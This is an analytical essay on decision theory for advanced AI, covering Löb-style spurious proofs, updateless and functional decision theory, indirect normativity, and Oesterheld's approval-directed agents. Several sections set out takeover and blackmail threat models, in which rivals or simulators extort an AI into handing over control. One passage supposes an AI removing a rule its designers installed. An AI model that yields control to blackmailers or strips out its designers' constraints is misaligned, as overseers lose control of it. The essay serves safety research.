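If nobody finishes the theory in time, designers could take Bostrom's indirect route and leave the AI to find the theory. Soares and Fallenstein accept that this wouldn't require a complete theory, but they aren't sure people understand decision theory well enough even to trust an AI with the search.

That is quite a large concession to Christiano. If a partial understanding would be enough to delegate the rest, the two sides disagree about how much people need to understand first, and neither has said how to measure it.

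### What would have happened otherwise

The understanding Soares and Fallenstein want is mostly about counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. They want a procedure that identifies an agent's best action, given a description of any world and the agent in it, even if nobody could run the procedure. It would have to work for an agent that is itself a deterministic part of the world and will take only one action. They wrote that no satisfactory theory of counterfactuals existed for that case.

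Evidential decision theory gets into trouble with the arithmetic. The probability of an outcome given an action is

P(outcome given action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action)

If an AI understands its own code well enough to be certain that it won't take an action, the formula divides by zero and has no answer for that action. The designers could keep the AI slightly unsure of what it will do, but this creates a different problem. Suppose the AI would take the best action only if cosmic rays hit its hardware and corrupted its reasoning. Given that it takes the best action, it is probably damaged, and it would pay a lot for somebody to reset it. The best action can then look worse than a mediocre one, because the AI has confused the action's effects with its causes.

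Causal decision theory avoids this by using a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an action, one cuts the arrows leading into it, sets the action by hand and follows the arrows leading out. This works well if the diagram has a single point labelled "the AI's action". But a real AI's action consists of events in a huge number of transistors, perhaps spread over several machines, and it isn't obvious which of these events the label covers. Some actions may also take so much computation that the machine overheats and changes the result, and a diagram that leaves out the transistors may not show this.

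Even with a perfect diagram, this method can lead an AI to consider impossible situations. Suppose an AI plays a game against an exact copy of itself, and each must cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the copy cooperates. The AI follows causal decision theory, so it treats p as fixed and expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. The expected payoffs include outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects, which can't happen when both run the same program.

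Logical decision theories are meant to exclude those outcomes by changing the result of the AI's algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. To do this, an AI would have to recognise its own algorithm in another machine, possibly in a different programming language. It would also have to deal with an opponent that does the same as the AI 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, or one that has a rough model of how the AI thinks. Soares and Fallenstein couldn't give a general account of which other calculations should change along with the AI's own.

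Using proofs might seem to avoid all this. If an AI knows its own code and a program that describes its world, then "if my program outputs this action, I get $10" is a mathematical statement. A proof of it would automatically take every copy of the AI into account.

### The five-and-ten problem

The five-and-ten problem is a simple case in which this approach fails. An AI can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it prefers more money. Let A be the bill it takes and U the number of dollars it ends up with. The AI knows its own code. It spends a long time looking for a proof of any pair of statements of this form:

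- If A = 5, then U = x.
- If A = 10, then U = y.

If the agent finds a proof of a pair in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks safe, because the obvious pair has x = 5 and y = 10.

Let P be the pair of statements "if A = 5, then U = 5" and "if A = 10, then U = 0", where A is the bill the AI takes and U is the amount it gets. The second statement sounds false, since anyone who takes the $10 bill gets $10. In standard logic, though, an "if … then" statement is false only when the first part is true and the second part is false. If the AI takes the $5, "A = 10" is false, so "if A = 10, then U = 0" is true, and so is "if A = 10, then U = 1,000,000".

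The AI can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose my search will find a proof of P.
2. Then I will have found a pair in which x is greater than y, so I will take the $5.
3. The first statement in P is then true because I get $5, and the second is true because I don't take the $10.
4. So if P is provable, P is true.

The four steps start by supposing that P has a proof, so they show that if P is provable, then P is true. According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, any reasonably strong system of arithmetic that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The AI's system can carry out the four steps, so it can prove P. Given long enough to search, the AI finds the proof and takes the $5.

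Everything the AI proved is true, but it mistakenly treated "if A = 10, then U = 0" as the answer to "what would I get if I took the $10?" The statement is true only because the AI won't take the $10, so it contains no information about what the AI would get by taking it.

Soares and Fallenstein describe the same trap for a procedure that evaluates someone else's program. The program always chooses Low, which is worth 1, although Medium is worth 2 and High is worth 3. The procedure can prove that the program never chooses Medium. Since anything follows from a false supposition, it can then prove that choosing Medium leads to the best outcome, and it may recommend Medium over High. They ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would also count as an agent that could have chosen High.

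An AI that reasons about itself can avoid this problem by starting with the best outcome and looking for a proof that some action leads to it. If it finds none, it tries the next best outcome, and so on. With the two bills, it first looks for an action that leads to $10, finds the ordinary proof that taking the $10 bill does, and takes it. It can't find a misleading proof that taking the $5 bill leads to $10, because it would then take the $5 bill and get $5, and so would have proved something false.

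The repair gives the right answer without explaining what a counterfactual is. It also requires the AI to know whether a proof exists, which no real computer can always determine, and it gives the AI no way to choose when the outcome depends on chance. An AI that used probabilities instead would have to calculate them given an action it may be certain not to take, which again means dividing by zero.

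An AI that chooses by proof can also do badly because it predicts too well. Suppose it plays a game with a person in which each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The person has heard that the AI is a very good predictor, so they confidently write 9. The AI predicts this, writes 1 and gets $1.

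Today's leading AI systems do not choose by searching for proofs about their own code, and no sensible person would take the $5. The five-and-ten problem could even count in Christiano's favour, since Hugh would rate taking the $10 more highly without needing a theory of counterfactuals. But Hugh can do this only because he already has some way of imagining what would happen if he took the other bill. He can't write that method down, so nobody can check how well it works in less familiar cases, such as judging what an AI should do when other people are predicting its choices and thousands of copies of it are running.

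### An AI with preferences over all of mathematics

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) describes decisions from the AI's point of view. The AI has its own code and a record of everything it remembers and senses, and it must produce some output. It considers what would happen if its code produced one output instead of another, including in every program that runs the same code or different code that always gives the same result. Dai treats the physical universe as one such program. The AI may not know which program the universe is, so its designers give it preferences about how a whole list of programs should run. It then picks the output with the highest expected utility over the list.

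An example called counterfactual mugging shows what is unusual about this. An AI has $100. A reliable predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, asks the AI for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the AI $10,000, but only if the AI would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. The AI can no longer gain anything by paying, and most ways of reasoning would have it keep the money. Dai's AI does not stop caring about the tails case after it sees heads. If the predictor is perfect, it calculates:

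- Pay: ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050
- Refuse: ½ × $100 + ½ × $100 = $100

So it pays. This is what makes the theory "updateless".

Dai then extended the list of programs as far as possible. The cosmologist Max Tegmark has proposed that everything that exists mathematically also exists physically. If so, the designers would have to give the AI preferences over all mathematical structures, perhaps as a utility function over combinations of sentences in set theory. The AI would try to "optimise" mathematics, or at least the parts that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about. It couldn't change whether 7 is prime, but it could affect the result of a calculation that contains a copy of itself. Dai thought that a general decision theory should assume preferences over all mathematical structures by default, because nobody can rule out that Tegmark is right or that people care directly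 about some of these structures.

But nobody can write such preferences down. Dai listed this as an open problem, along with how to reason under uncertainty about mathematics, and one of the first people to comment on his post thought that programmers would never manage it by hand. People can act on their preferences, but those preferences are too extensive to state in full. They are in the structure of the human mind, and although computers may one day be able to work out their consequences, nobody can transfer them to a computer by typing them in.

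Even a simple preference is hard to specify in this form. Suppose somebody wants as many paperclips as possible. They would have to define a paperclip in every mathematical structure, including those with nothing like space or time. They would also have to decide how much each structure matters, and there is no natural way to do this. Some structures are so large that tiny effects on them could outweigh everything in our universe. The AI's program also gives only one output for any given input, so a structure in which it gives a different output is contradictory. The designers would therefore be giving the AI preferences about logically impossible things, which is the counterfactuals problem again.

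Another commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggested a much simpler rule: "do what my creator would want me to do". If the AI's creator had enough time and computing power, they could write a table listing the best output for every possible input. The AI would do what that table says for its situation. A different commenter suggested calling this "pass the buck" decision theory. It is close to what Christiano proposed three years later.

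It is also a serious problem for anyone who wants to build Dai's AI. If people can't write down the AI's preferences, they will have to get them from a model of a person, as Christiano suggests. But if they trust the model's output on what is good in every possible mathematical structure, they should probably also trust its output on what the AI should do.

Dai's supporters can reply that the table already contains some decision theory. Suppose the creator wants the AI to have as much money as possible. Before the coin toss, the creator wants an AI that will pay if the coin lands heads. After seeing heads, the creator might prefer it to keep the $100. The commenter's version uses what the creator would have wanted when writing the code, so it gives the updateless answer. Somebody has to choose which moment "what my creator would want" refers to, and that choice determines whether the AI pays,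 which is what the theories disagree about.

### Installing a theory and understanding one

People might study decision theory to install the result in an AI, or to stop being confused about what a good decision is. These aims are easy to mix up. Installing a theory requires a complete version that a computer can at least approximate, and good grounds for thinking it correct, while even an incomplete theory can clear up a lot of confusion.

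MIRI wants a decision theory mainly for the understanding it would provide. Soares and Fallenstein say they aren't directly looking for practical algorithms, but they think people can't have much confidence in a practical method for making good decisions unless they can say what a good decision is. Testing isn't enough, because a method can pass its tests for the wrong reasons. For example, Bird and Layzell reported in 2002 that a program had evolved a circuit to produce a regular electrical oscillation, but the circuit did so by using the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplifying signals from nearby computers.

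The agenda uses chess to show how an impractical ideal can help. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a famous chess-playing "machine", must have a person inside, because in chess no move follows necessarily from the position. There was a person inside, but Poe was wrong about chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly, by following every possible line of play to the end and working backwards. No computer can do this for a whole game, but Soares and Fallenstein think it would have been hard to justify confidence in any practical chess program without Shannon's idea. They want a similar ideal for decisions in general.

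Somebody on LessWrong worried that the research would also help people build unsafe AI. If it raised the chance of safe AI tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but the chance of unsafe AI by only a tenth, from 50% to 55%, the harm would still be more than five times the benefit. The defender of the research replied that most people thought decision theory was a very small part of what it takes to build AI. This seems to have been right, since companies have built today's systems by training large neural networks and have hardly used this research. But it also makes installing a decision theory look less realistic, because a trained network has no obvious place to put one.

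There is also no agreed decision theory to install. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticises one of the main candidates, functional decision theory. He had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on it for a journal, which rejected the paper. He objects, among other things, that the theory requires an agent to imagine a fixed calculation coming out differently, and he knows of no good way to suppose something impossible. When mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Reasoning this way about one's own choice is the mistake in the five-and-ten problem. Functional decision theory recommends taking only one of Newcomb's boxes, so on this reading, if it recommended taking both, the closed box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

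He also asks how much else should change under the supposition. The theory might recommend one act in this problem and a different act in a second problem. If an agent supposes that the theory recommends something else in this problem, should the agent assume that the theory's advice about the second problem stays the same? If not, the agent might choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of acting differently in the second.

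Some of the disagreement is about which answers are right, and further mathematics won't resolve that. Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who will never face blackmail again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because someone who would refuse is less likely to be threatened. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since the threat has already arrived. He admits he can't prove it from premises that both sides accept, and he doesn't think Yudkowsky and Soares can prove the opposite.

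Comparing who ends up better off doesn't settle the matter either. Someone already facing a threat does better by following causal decision theory, but someone who follows functional decision theory may do better over a lifetime because they receive fewer threats. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should consider the whole lifetime, but points out that the best design still depends on the environment. If somebody punished agents for using functional decision theory, the engineer should use something else.

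He would rather keep causal decision theory and change what the agent cares about. In his example, a woman called Twinky and her clone are under arrest. Each gets one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish Twinky confesses, whatever she expects her clone to do. But suppose she cares as much about her clone's sentence as her own and so counts the total number of years:

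| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| Twinky confesses | 10 years | 10 years |

Staying silent is now never worse for her and sometimes much better, so she stays silent without needing a new decision theory. Similarly, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in won't pay a blackmailer.

This is a useful option for designers, but it has drawbacks. An AI that is proud enough to refuse blackmail might also be too proud to accept a reasonable compromise. Such an AI would also still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. That doesn't bother Schwarz, because he thinks such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours. But software is likely to face them more often than people do.

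Designers may be able to decide what to build without settling every philosophical dispute. A defender of causal decision theory who would train herself to take one box before meeting the predictor in Newcomb's problem can, for the same reason, agree to build an AI that takes one box. This agreement may not cover predictions made before the AI was built, but it makes the lack of a settled theory less alarming and weakens the claim that people must find the correct one before building anything.

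The case for research as a way to reduce confusion is stronger, though not everyone accepts that decision theory is suited to the job. Brian Weatherson argues in *The End of Decision Theory* that the theory describes how a certain kind of idealised decider decides. He thinks this is useful for explaining real behaviour, but not for telling people how to choose. In his view, people shouldn't even try to be more like the ideal decider, because much of what it does makes sense only because it is so different from them. For example, a decider that can think instantly never has to ask whether to keep thinking, and a person who copied it might never get anything done.

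Weatherson is writing about people, but a real AI also has limited time and computing power. If he is right, a good practical AI might not approximate an ideal decider, and the comparison with chess would be misleading. MIRI's researchers could answer that they want a different ideal. Their agenda includes work on agents that are part of the world they reason about and can't work out everything that follows from what they know. Such an ideal would be closer to a real AI, but nobody has produced it yet.

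More generally, Dai didn't know how a team could become confident that its new ideas were the last word, even if they were as good as Bayesian decision theory or Solomonoff induction. A commenter on his 2009 post had hoped that safe decision-making would turn out to have a simple mathematical core, as some other vague ideas had. Among the examples were Bayesian decision theory, which made the idea of rational choice precise, and Solomonoff induction, which did the same for the idea that simple explanations are more likely to be true. Dai later answered that both had looked really good at some point and then turned out to be incomplete or not quite right. For instance, Soares and Fallenstein point out that Solomonoff induction treats the reasoner as separate from the world it is trying to predict, but any real AI is part of that world.

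This is a strong objection to installing a theory permanently in a very powerful AI. It is a weaker objection to the other reason for the research, because people could find the gap in Solomonoff induction only after somebody had stated the theory precisely. Christiano's side also has a problem to answer, since designers who rely on an idealised judge don't have to find the final theory themselves, but still have to set up a process of reflection that could find it without going badly wrong along the way.

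## Whether the idealised person can protect the process that consults them

The deliberator, meaning the person or team whose conclusions define the AI's goal, might be able to keep its own reflection from going wrong. If the deliberator is a group of careful researchers, they will know at least as much as we do about how their thinking could go wrong, and they will have far more time to guard against it. Someone still has to build an outer AI, which estimates what the deliberator would conclude and acts on it, but its builders might be able to leave decision theory to the researchers.

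A commenter on LessWrong took this view in 2013 while defending their own variant of Christiano's proposal. Where Christiano's AI reconstructs a person from recordings, the commenter's version uses emulations that humans design, meaning working computer models of particular people's minds. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The deliberator can be a team of emulated researchers.
2. The team can foresee any danger that we can foresee.
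3. The team can refuse to bargain with anybody, and refuse to use tools it doesn't understand well, until it is ready.
4. So a team that starts out sane enough will protect its own deliberation.
5. The outer AI only has to work out what the team decides and carry it out.

Someone who accepts this can agree with Yudkowsky that a mistake about decision theory could be disastrous. They only deny that the designers have to rule out such mistakes in advance.

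### The 2013 thread

The commenter was replying to a post called *An argument against indirect normativity*. Its author claimed to have found a new objection to Christiano's approach and said that Christiano, after discussing it with them, agreed that it was serious. The author didn't state the objection, saying only that it involved "basilisks" and that anybody who understood both ideas should be able to put them together in about five minutes.

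The word "basilisk" comes from Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted on LessWrong in 2010 about a future AI that threatens to torture people who knew it might exist but didn't help create it. According to Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky banned discussion of it on the site for several years, under a general policy against spreading potentially harmful information.

The secrecy makes the objection very hard to assess. Several readers thought they had worked it out, but they mostly discussed it in private, so they may have had different arguments in mind. One of them found a version that seemed too speculative to be the biggest problem with Christiano's proposal. When the commenter brought up the emulated researchers, the post's author conceded that the problem would go away if they could resist all blackmail while knowing that a powerful AI existed and that they were in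 a simulation. So the objection seems to require a deliberator who might give in to blackmail.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think Christiano's approach was on the right track, but that blackmail threatened other designs too. He thought that unless the designers had prepared for it, a distant attacker could use blackmail to take over any AI that ended up with a logical decision theory, whether or not its goal was specified indirectly. He didn't think causal decision theory would be safe either, because an AI that follows it will give in to anyone who can credibly commit to carrying out a threat.

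The attacker can be distant because an agent with a logical decision theory takes account of what others predict about it. If it works out that another AI would punish it for refusing a demand, it might comply without ever receiving a message. The same ability lets two exact copies cooperate without communicating. But an agent that can cooperate this way won't necessarily give in to threats, as noted on the Alignment Forum. The two agents would also need to know a great deal about each other, and trust each other a great deal, before it made sense to carry out a threat.

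### A blackmail game

A small example shows why it can help to be someone who refuses. A blackmailer demands $30 from a target and threatens to do $100 of damage if she doesn't pay. Making the threat costs him $5, and carrying it out costs him another $10. Compared with what they would have had if he had left her alone, they end up with:

| What happens | Blackmailer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| He makes no threat | $0 | $0 |
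| He threatens and she pays | +$25 | −$30 |
| He threatens, she refuses, he backs down | −$5 | $0 |
| He threatens, she refuses, he carries it out | −$15 | −$100 |

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture that the economist Daniel Ellsberg gave in 1959, analyses a game like this. The victim can resist or comply, and the blackmailer can accept her choice or punish her. Ellsberg's main point was that threats are usually somewhat implausible, because carrying them out leaves the blackmailer worse off. Here, once the victim has resisted, he loses $5 if he backs down and $15 if he punishes her, so he would rather back down. To lose as little as possible on average, she should comply only if she thinks there is more than a 30% chance that he will punish her.

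Now suppose he has set up a machine that will do the damage automatically unless she pays, so she is certain to lose $100 if she refuses. If she follows causal decision theory, she pays the $30.

But the blackmailer has to decide whether to make the threat in the first place. If q is the probability that she will pay, then with the machine in place he expects to gain

q × $25 − (1 − q) × $15 = $40q − $15

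This is positive only if q is above 37.5%. If he can tell that she would always refuse, threatening her would just cost him $15, so he leaves her alone.

*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky making the same point using the example of a rock. Nobody threatens a rock, since it can't respond. He argues that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, because it can always behave like one. He allows an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of deciding.

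A policy of refusal works less well against a blackmailer who predicts badly. Suppose he threatens only the targets he expects to pay, and he predicts each target correctly 90% of the time. A target who would pay loses $27 on average, which is 90% of $30. A target who would refuse loses $10, which is 10% of $100, so refusing is better. If he is right 70% of the time, the losses are $21 and $30, so paying is better. The two policies lose the same amount when his accuracy is about 77%.

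It also fails against a blackmailer who threatens everybody regardless. He might be stupid, or he might have committed to this in the hope that targets would notice and drop their policies of refusal. If neither side gives way, he loses $15 and she loses $100. Each therefore wants to commit first, so that the other has to adapt. Researchers call this a commitment race.

Yudkowsky considers such races irrational. According to Alignment Forum, he argues that sane agents should strongly oppose anyone who threatens to bring about the opposite of what others value, because they wouldn't want to live in a world where people commonly negotiate that way. This is a good reason to want everyone to refuse, but it doesn't show that any particular agent will be safe if it does. In the 2013 thread, Yudkowsky said that nobody yet knew how to describe a "no-blackmail equilibrium", a stable situation in which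 nobody gains from blackmail. Researchers at MIRI's workshops were working on it.

### Blackmail and hard bargaining

The commenter who defended the emulated researchers doubted that blackmail was distinct from ordinary bargaining. Perhaps people just use the word when an opponent bargains against them very unfairly, in which case the solution is to learn to bargain well, and to avoid strong opponents until then.

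We can reproduce the difficulty with the numbers in the game. Suppose the target has caught a disease that will cost her $100 unless she buys a drug from a pharmacist for $30. She can pay $30 or lose $100, the same choice she had when the blackmailer set up his machine. But most people would tell her to buy the drug and not to pay the blackmailer.

One obvious difference is that she loses nothing if the blackmailer leaves her alone, but loses $100 if the pharmacist does. Vladimir Nesov, a frequent writer on decision theory at LessWrong, asks in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* (2010) why this "default" should matter, since nobody is offering to leave her alone by the time she has to choose. He suggests that "blackmail" is what it feels like when someone's mind decides against cooperating for reasons they can't inspect. If so, "don't give in to blackmail" is little help as a rule, because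 almost all the difficulty is in deciding which situations count as blackmail.

People don't always agree about the default either. One reader of Nesov's post imagined a bystander who will save a drowning child only if someone pays him $1,000. By default he would do nothing, but his demand still feels like blackmail, probably because he ought to save the child anyway. When firefighters go on strike, the city and the union can each accuse the other of endangering people.

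Lawyers have a similar rule. Berman (2010), in *Blackmail*, says that it is ordinarily permissible to threaten to do something if it is permissible to do it, and he calls such a threat bargaining. Threatening to do something impermissible is extortion. One exception to the rule is blackmail in the everyday sense, since someone may be free to reveal a secret and free to ask for money, but not to ask for money in return for keeping the secret. An AI could use the rule only if it already knew what was permissible.

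A more promising test is whether the target would be better off if everyone expected her to refuse. She would be better off in the blackmail case, because the blackmailer wouldn't threaten her, but not in the pharmacist case, because the pharmacist would keep the drug and she would lose $100. This fits Yudkowsky's remark, in the passage about the rock, that an agent gains from being able to respond to offers of mutually beneficial trade but not from being able to respond to threats.

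But to apply this test, an agent has to work out what the other party would have done if it had expected a refusal. That is a counterfactual about the agent's own way of deciding, and Soares and Fallenstein said nobody had a satisfactory theory of such counterfactuals. The answer also depends on facts about the other party, who has a strong incentive to lie. A blackmailer wants his target to believe that he was going to do the damage anyway, and that the $30 is a reasonable fee for stopping.

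The emulated researchers might not need to distinguish threats from good deals. They could refuse all bargaining until they understand it better. They would then turn down some good deals along with the threats, but in a simulation they may have little to lose by waiting. They would also have ordinary human instincts for recognising threats, which the outer AI might lack.

### Whether the team could protect itself

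Nobody can emulate a human mind yet, which is a practical problem for any proposal that needs emulations. People may build a very powerful AI first, and its designers would then have to rely on a model learned from human behaviour. Such a model might be accurate in most situations but wrong about how a person would react to a threat from a superintelligence, because there are no recorded examples to learn from.

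If the emulations work, they can probably foresee whatever we can foresee, as long as the designers choose the right people and share what they know with them. But this covers only the dangers that somebody has already noticed. Yudkowsky argued in the thread that there are many small problems like blackmail, any of which could be fatal without warning to people who hadn't thought something fairly complicated through in advance. The commenter could answer that the team has much longer to think than any designers do. The commenter also held that the only serious problems for such a team would be ones that nobody could solve.

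Another LessWrong user suggested, as a compromise for proposals like Christiano's, that people should do enough thinking in advance to give the deliberators a core set of considerations from which they could work out the rest. This seems sensible, and blackmail would surely belong in the core set. But that means doing some of the research on decision theory before building the AI.

More foresight can also make a team easier to threaten. Researchers in a sealed simulation can't receive messages from outside, but they might start to think about who else could be predicting or simulating them, and what those others might want. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* proposes metacosmology, a field that would study what kinds of intelligent life could arise under other simple laws of physics and what those beings would value. Kosoy thinks it could be useful, but warns that the knowledge could be hazardous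 and that people would need to commit beforehand not to accept blackmail from possible simulators. A team that wants to foresee every danger would eventually have reason to look into this, and it would have to settle on a policy of refusal before it knew much about the threats.

The ability to refuse is the most plausible part of the argument. A simulated team writes the outer AI's goal, so it could give in to a blackmailer and write the blackmailer's wishes into it. But the team doesn't have to write anything until it is ready, and it can leave alone powerful programs it doesn't understand. Eventually, though, it has to decide whether it understands bargaining well enough to stop waiting, using only the understanding it has at that point.

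Adopting a policy of refusal is also different from sticking to it. *worrying less about acausal extortion* makes the useful observation that someone can understand a decision theory very deeply without implementing it. The researchers might prove that refusing is best and still give in when the threat is frightening enough. Whether they do could depend on how they organise themselves. Suppose there are ten of them, each with an independent 5% chance of giving in to a particular threat:

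- If any one of them can give the blackmailer what he wants, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In the blackmail game, that is just enough to make the threat worthwhile.
- If all ten have to agree, the chance is practically zero.

If they are all copies of the same person and react the same way, the chance is 5% under both rules. So a team can be much harder to blackmail than a single person, but only if its members differ and none of them can act alone.

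These points make it plausible that the team could protect itself, though they don't prove that it would be safe. A group of sensible people who knew about the danger, had plenty of time and were under no pressure to make a deal might well avoid a bad one.

### If the outer AI loses first

All of these protections are inside the simulation, so the team can protect the AI's goal only if the outer AI keeps working out what the team would decide. The commenter saw this, and thought it more plausible that designers would get the outer AI's decision theory wrong, so that it lost a bargain and in effect abandoned the evaluation. They took this as a sign that people should understand bargaining and blackmail before building such an AI, even though they were defending leaving the problem to the team.

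This could happen if the outer AI were the target in the blackmail game. The blackmailer wants to know whether he will get his $30, so he has to predict what the outer AI will do, since it is the one that can pay him.

| | Outer AI would refuse | Outer AI would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Team would refuse | No threat, AI loses $0 | Threat, AI loses $30 |
| Team would pay | No threat, AI loses $0 | Threat, AI loses $30 |

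The two rows are the same because a team's policy of refusal doesn't discourage the blackmailer unless it changes what the outer AI would do. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, the researcher with the computer virus would have made the same $100 million from an AI with a wise team in its goal definition, if that AI still used causal decision theory to decide whether to pay.

The stakes could be much higher than $30. Suppose a rival demands that the outer AI hand over control of its computers, and has committed itself to destroying a city if the AI refuses. The AI is confident that the team would hate to see the city destroyed but isn't sure what the team would want done with the computers, so it gives them up. It bases this decision entirely on its best estimate of what the team values. But the rival now controls the computers, and nobody is working out what the team would decide any more.

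In that example, understanding the team's values better doesn't help the AI much, and could even help the rival, who can choose a more effective threat if the AI clearly understands what the team would hate to lose. The AI needs to learn early how the team would respond to threats. Suppose that in the game with the $30 demand, the AI will refuse if it has already worked out that the team would refuse, and will otherwise pay. The threat is worthwhile for the blackmailer if the chance of payment is above 37.5%, so the AI is safe only if the blackmailer thinks there is at least a 62.5% chance that it has already worked this out. The AI would be most vulnerable just after its designers switched it on, when it knew least about the team.

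The designers could isolate the outer AI from everyone else until it knew more. This would stop the rival from sending demands, although the rival might still commit to a threat and wait for the isolation to end. Isolation might not stop the kind of threat that worries Kosoy, since an isolated AI can still wonder whether somebody is simulating it. The designers would also have to keep it from thinking about certain subjects, which is harder than cutting off its communications.

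The designers could instead give the AI a fixed rule. "Never give in to threats" requires it to tell threats from trade. "Never bargain" avoids that problem and suits a team in a simulation quite well, but it would be hard to follow for an AI that acts in the world, where even buying electricity is a bargain. The designers would also have to prevent the AI from removing the rule. If it follows causal decision theory, it might choose to do so once a committed blackmailer had threatened it, because at that point paying has the better consequences.

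Installing a logical decision theory wouldn't be enough if Yudkowsky was right that such an AI is also open to blackmail without further preparation. The AI would also need an account of how to bargain with agents that can predict each other and make commitments. This account is less than a complete decision theory, and the outer AI might need only enough of it to avoid giving up something it could never get back. But the designers would have to supply that part, because the AI may face its first threat before it has learned what the team would say.

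Christiano's side can reasonably reply that the AI may not have to learn very much. It might guess that the team wouldn't want it to surrender control to a blackmailer as easily as it would guess that the team wouldn't want everybody to starve, especially if the designers had recorded the researchers saying so. That would take the AI well past 62.5%. But it would still have to act on the guess, and an AI that takes only its utility function from the team might give in anyway, just as it might take both of Newcomb's boxes when the team would take one.

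## Whose decision theory governs an AI that seeks approval

Christiano has the judge score actions so that the judge's views on blackmail or Newcomb's problem can guide the AI. But the AI still needs a way to choose actions to get a high score. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, worked out when the judge's decision theory controls the AI's behaviour and when the AI's own does. This depends mostly on what the judge has seen before giving the score.

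### Two decision theories in one system

In Oesterheld's model, an agent takes one action and an overseer then rates it. The agent cares only about getting the highest rating it can. The model takes the agent's beliefs about how the world works as given. The overseer knows everything the agent knows and sees which action it took. She may also observe some of what happened in the rest of the world, and she may know things about the designers' values that nobody could put into a form the agent can use.

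An overseer could rate actions by any standard, such as whether the agent kept its promises. Oesterheld assumes that the overseer's rating is an estimate of how good the world is according to the designers' utility function U. This assumption makes sense if the designers care about results, such as whether a car arrived on time without hurting anyone.

The overseer can make this estimate in two ways. If a is the action and o is whatever else she has observed, then

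- an evidential overseer gives the rating E[U | a, o], her estimate of U given that the agent took the action
- a causal overseer gives the rating E[U | do(a), o].

Christiano left the meaning of "do(a)" open, but Oesterheld always uses it in the causal sense. When the agent tries to get a high rating R, it can likewise reason evidentially and pick the action with the highest E[R | a], or reason causally and pick the one with the highest E[R | do(a)].

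An overseer who accepts causal decision theory may have to choose between rating an agent by what she expects it made and getting it to act as she thinks it should. Suppose the agent has faced Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, and she can't see what was in the closed box. She expects the agent to have made about $990,000 if it took one box and about $11,000 if it took both. Defenders of causal decision theory accept these estimates and deny only that anyone should use them to choose. But if she gives them as ratings, the agent will take one box, which she considers a mistake. If she thought, before learning what the agent did, that the box had a 50% chance of being full, she can use that probability instead and rate taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000. The agent will then take both, as she wants, but neither figure is what she believes it made.

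When people rate an AI, the wording of the question can affect which decision theory their ratings reflect. Asking "how well do you think that turned out?" encourages an evidential rating even from someone who believes in causal decision theory, while asking "was that the right choice?" may not.

### Whether the overseer looks in the box

The overseer could rate the agent knowing only which action it took, or she could first look in the closed box. The table shows what the agent does in each case.

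| | Evidential overseer | Causal overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential agent | Action alone: one box. After looking: one box | Action alone: both boxes. After looking: one box |
| Causal agent | Action alone: one box. After looking: both boxes | Action alone: both boxes. After looking: both boxes |

If the overseer rates the action alone, each action has a fixed rating. An evidential overseer rates taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. A causal agent believes that its choice can't affect what is in the box, but the choice does affect its rating, so it takes one box. A causal overseer rates taking both boxes $1,000 higher than taking one. An evidential agent therefore takes both, even though it expects less money, because it maximises its rating, not its money. In both cases, the overseer's decision theory determines what the agent does. Christiano had already made this point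 without proving it.

If the overseer looks in the box before rating the agent, she knows exactly how much it made, and both kinds of overseer would give a rating equal to the payout. The agent's own decision theory therefore determines its choice. It acts as it would if it were playing for the money, so an evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes both.

Looking in the box doesn't strictly meet the condition that Oesterheld sets for this second result. He requires that, given the overseer's observations, learning the action would not change her estimate of U. An overseer who sees the final payout meets this condition, because she doesn't need to know the action to tell how much money the agent got. But an overseer who sees only that the closed box is full still needs to know whether the agent also took the other $1,000. The proof still holds, because it uses the condition only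 to show that causal and evidential overseers would give the same rating, which they also do in this case.

The rest of the proof relies on the overseer knowing at least as much as the agent. The agent can't expect her extra knowledge to move her estimate in any particular direction, because if it could, it should already have changed its own estimate. So when both kinds of overseer would give the same rating, the agent's expected rating for an action equals its own expectation of U, calculated by its own theory.

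For the opposite case, Oesterheld requires that the overseer's observations add nothing to what she can infer from the action. In his version of Newcomb's problem, somebody secretly invests the winnings in whatever is valuable according to U, so the overseer never sees any money. The condition can also hold if the agent's choice is correlated with the choices of similar agents too far away for anyone to check on.

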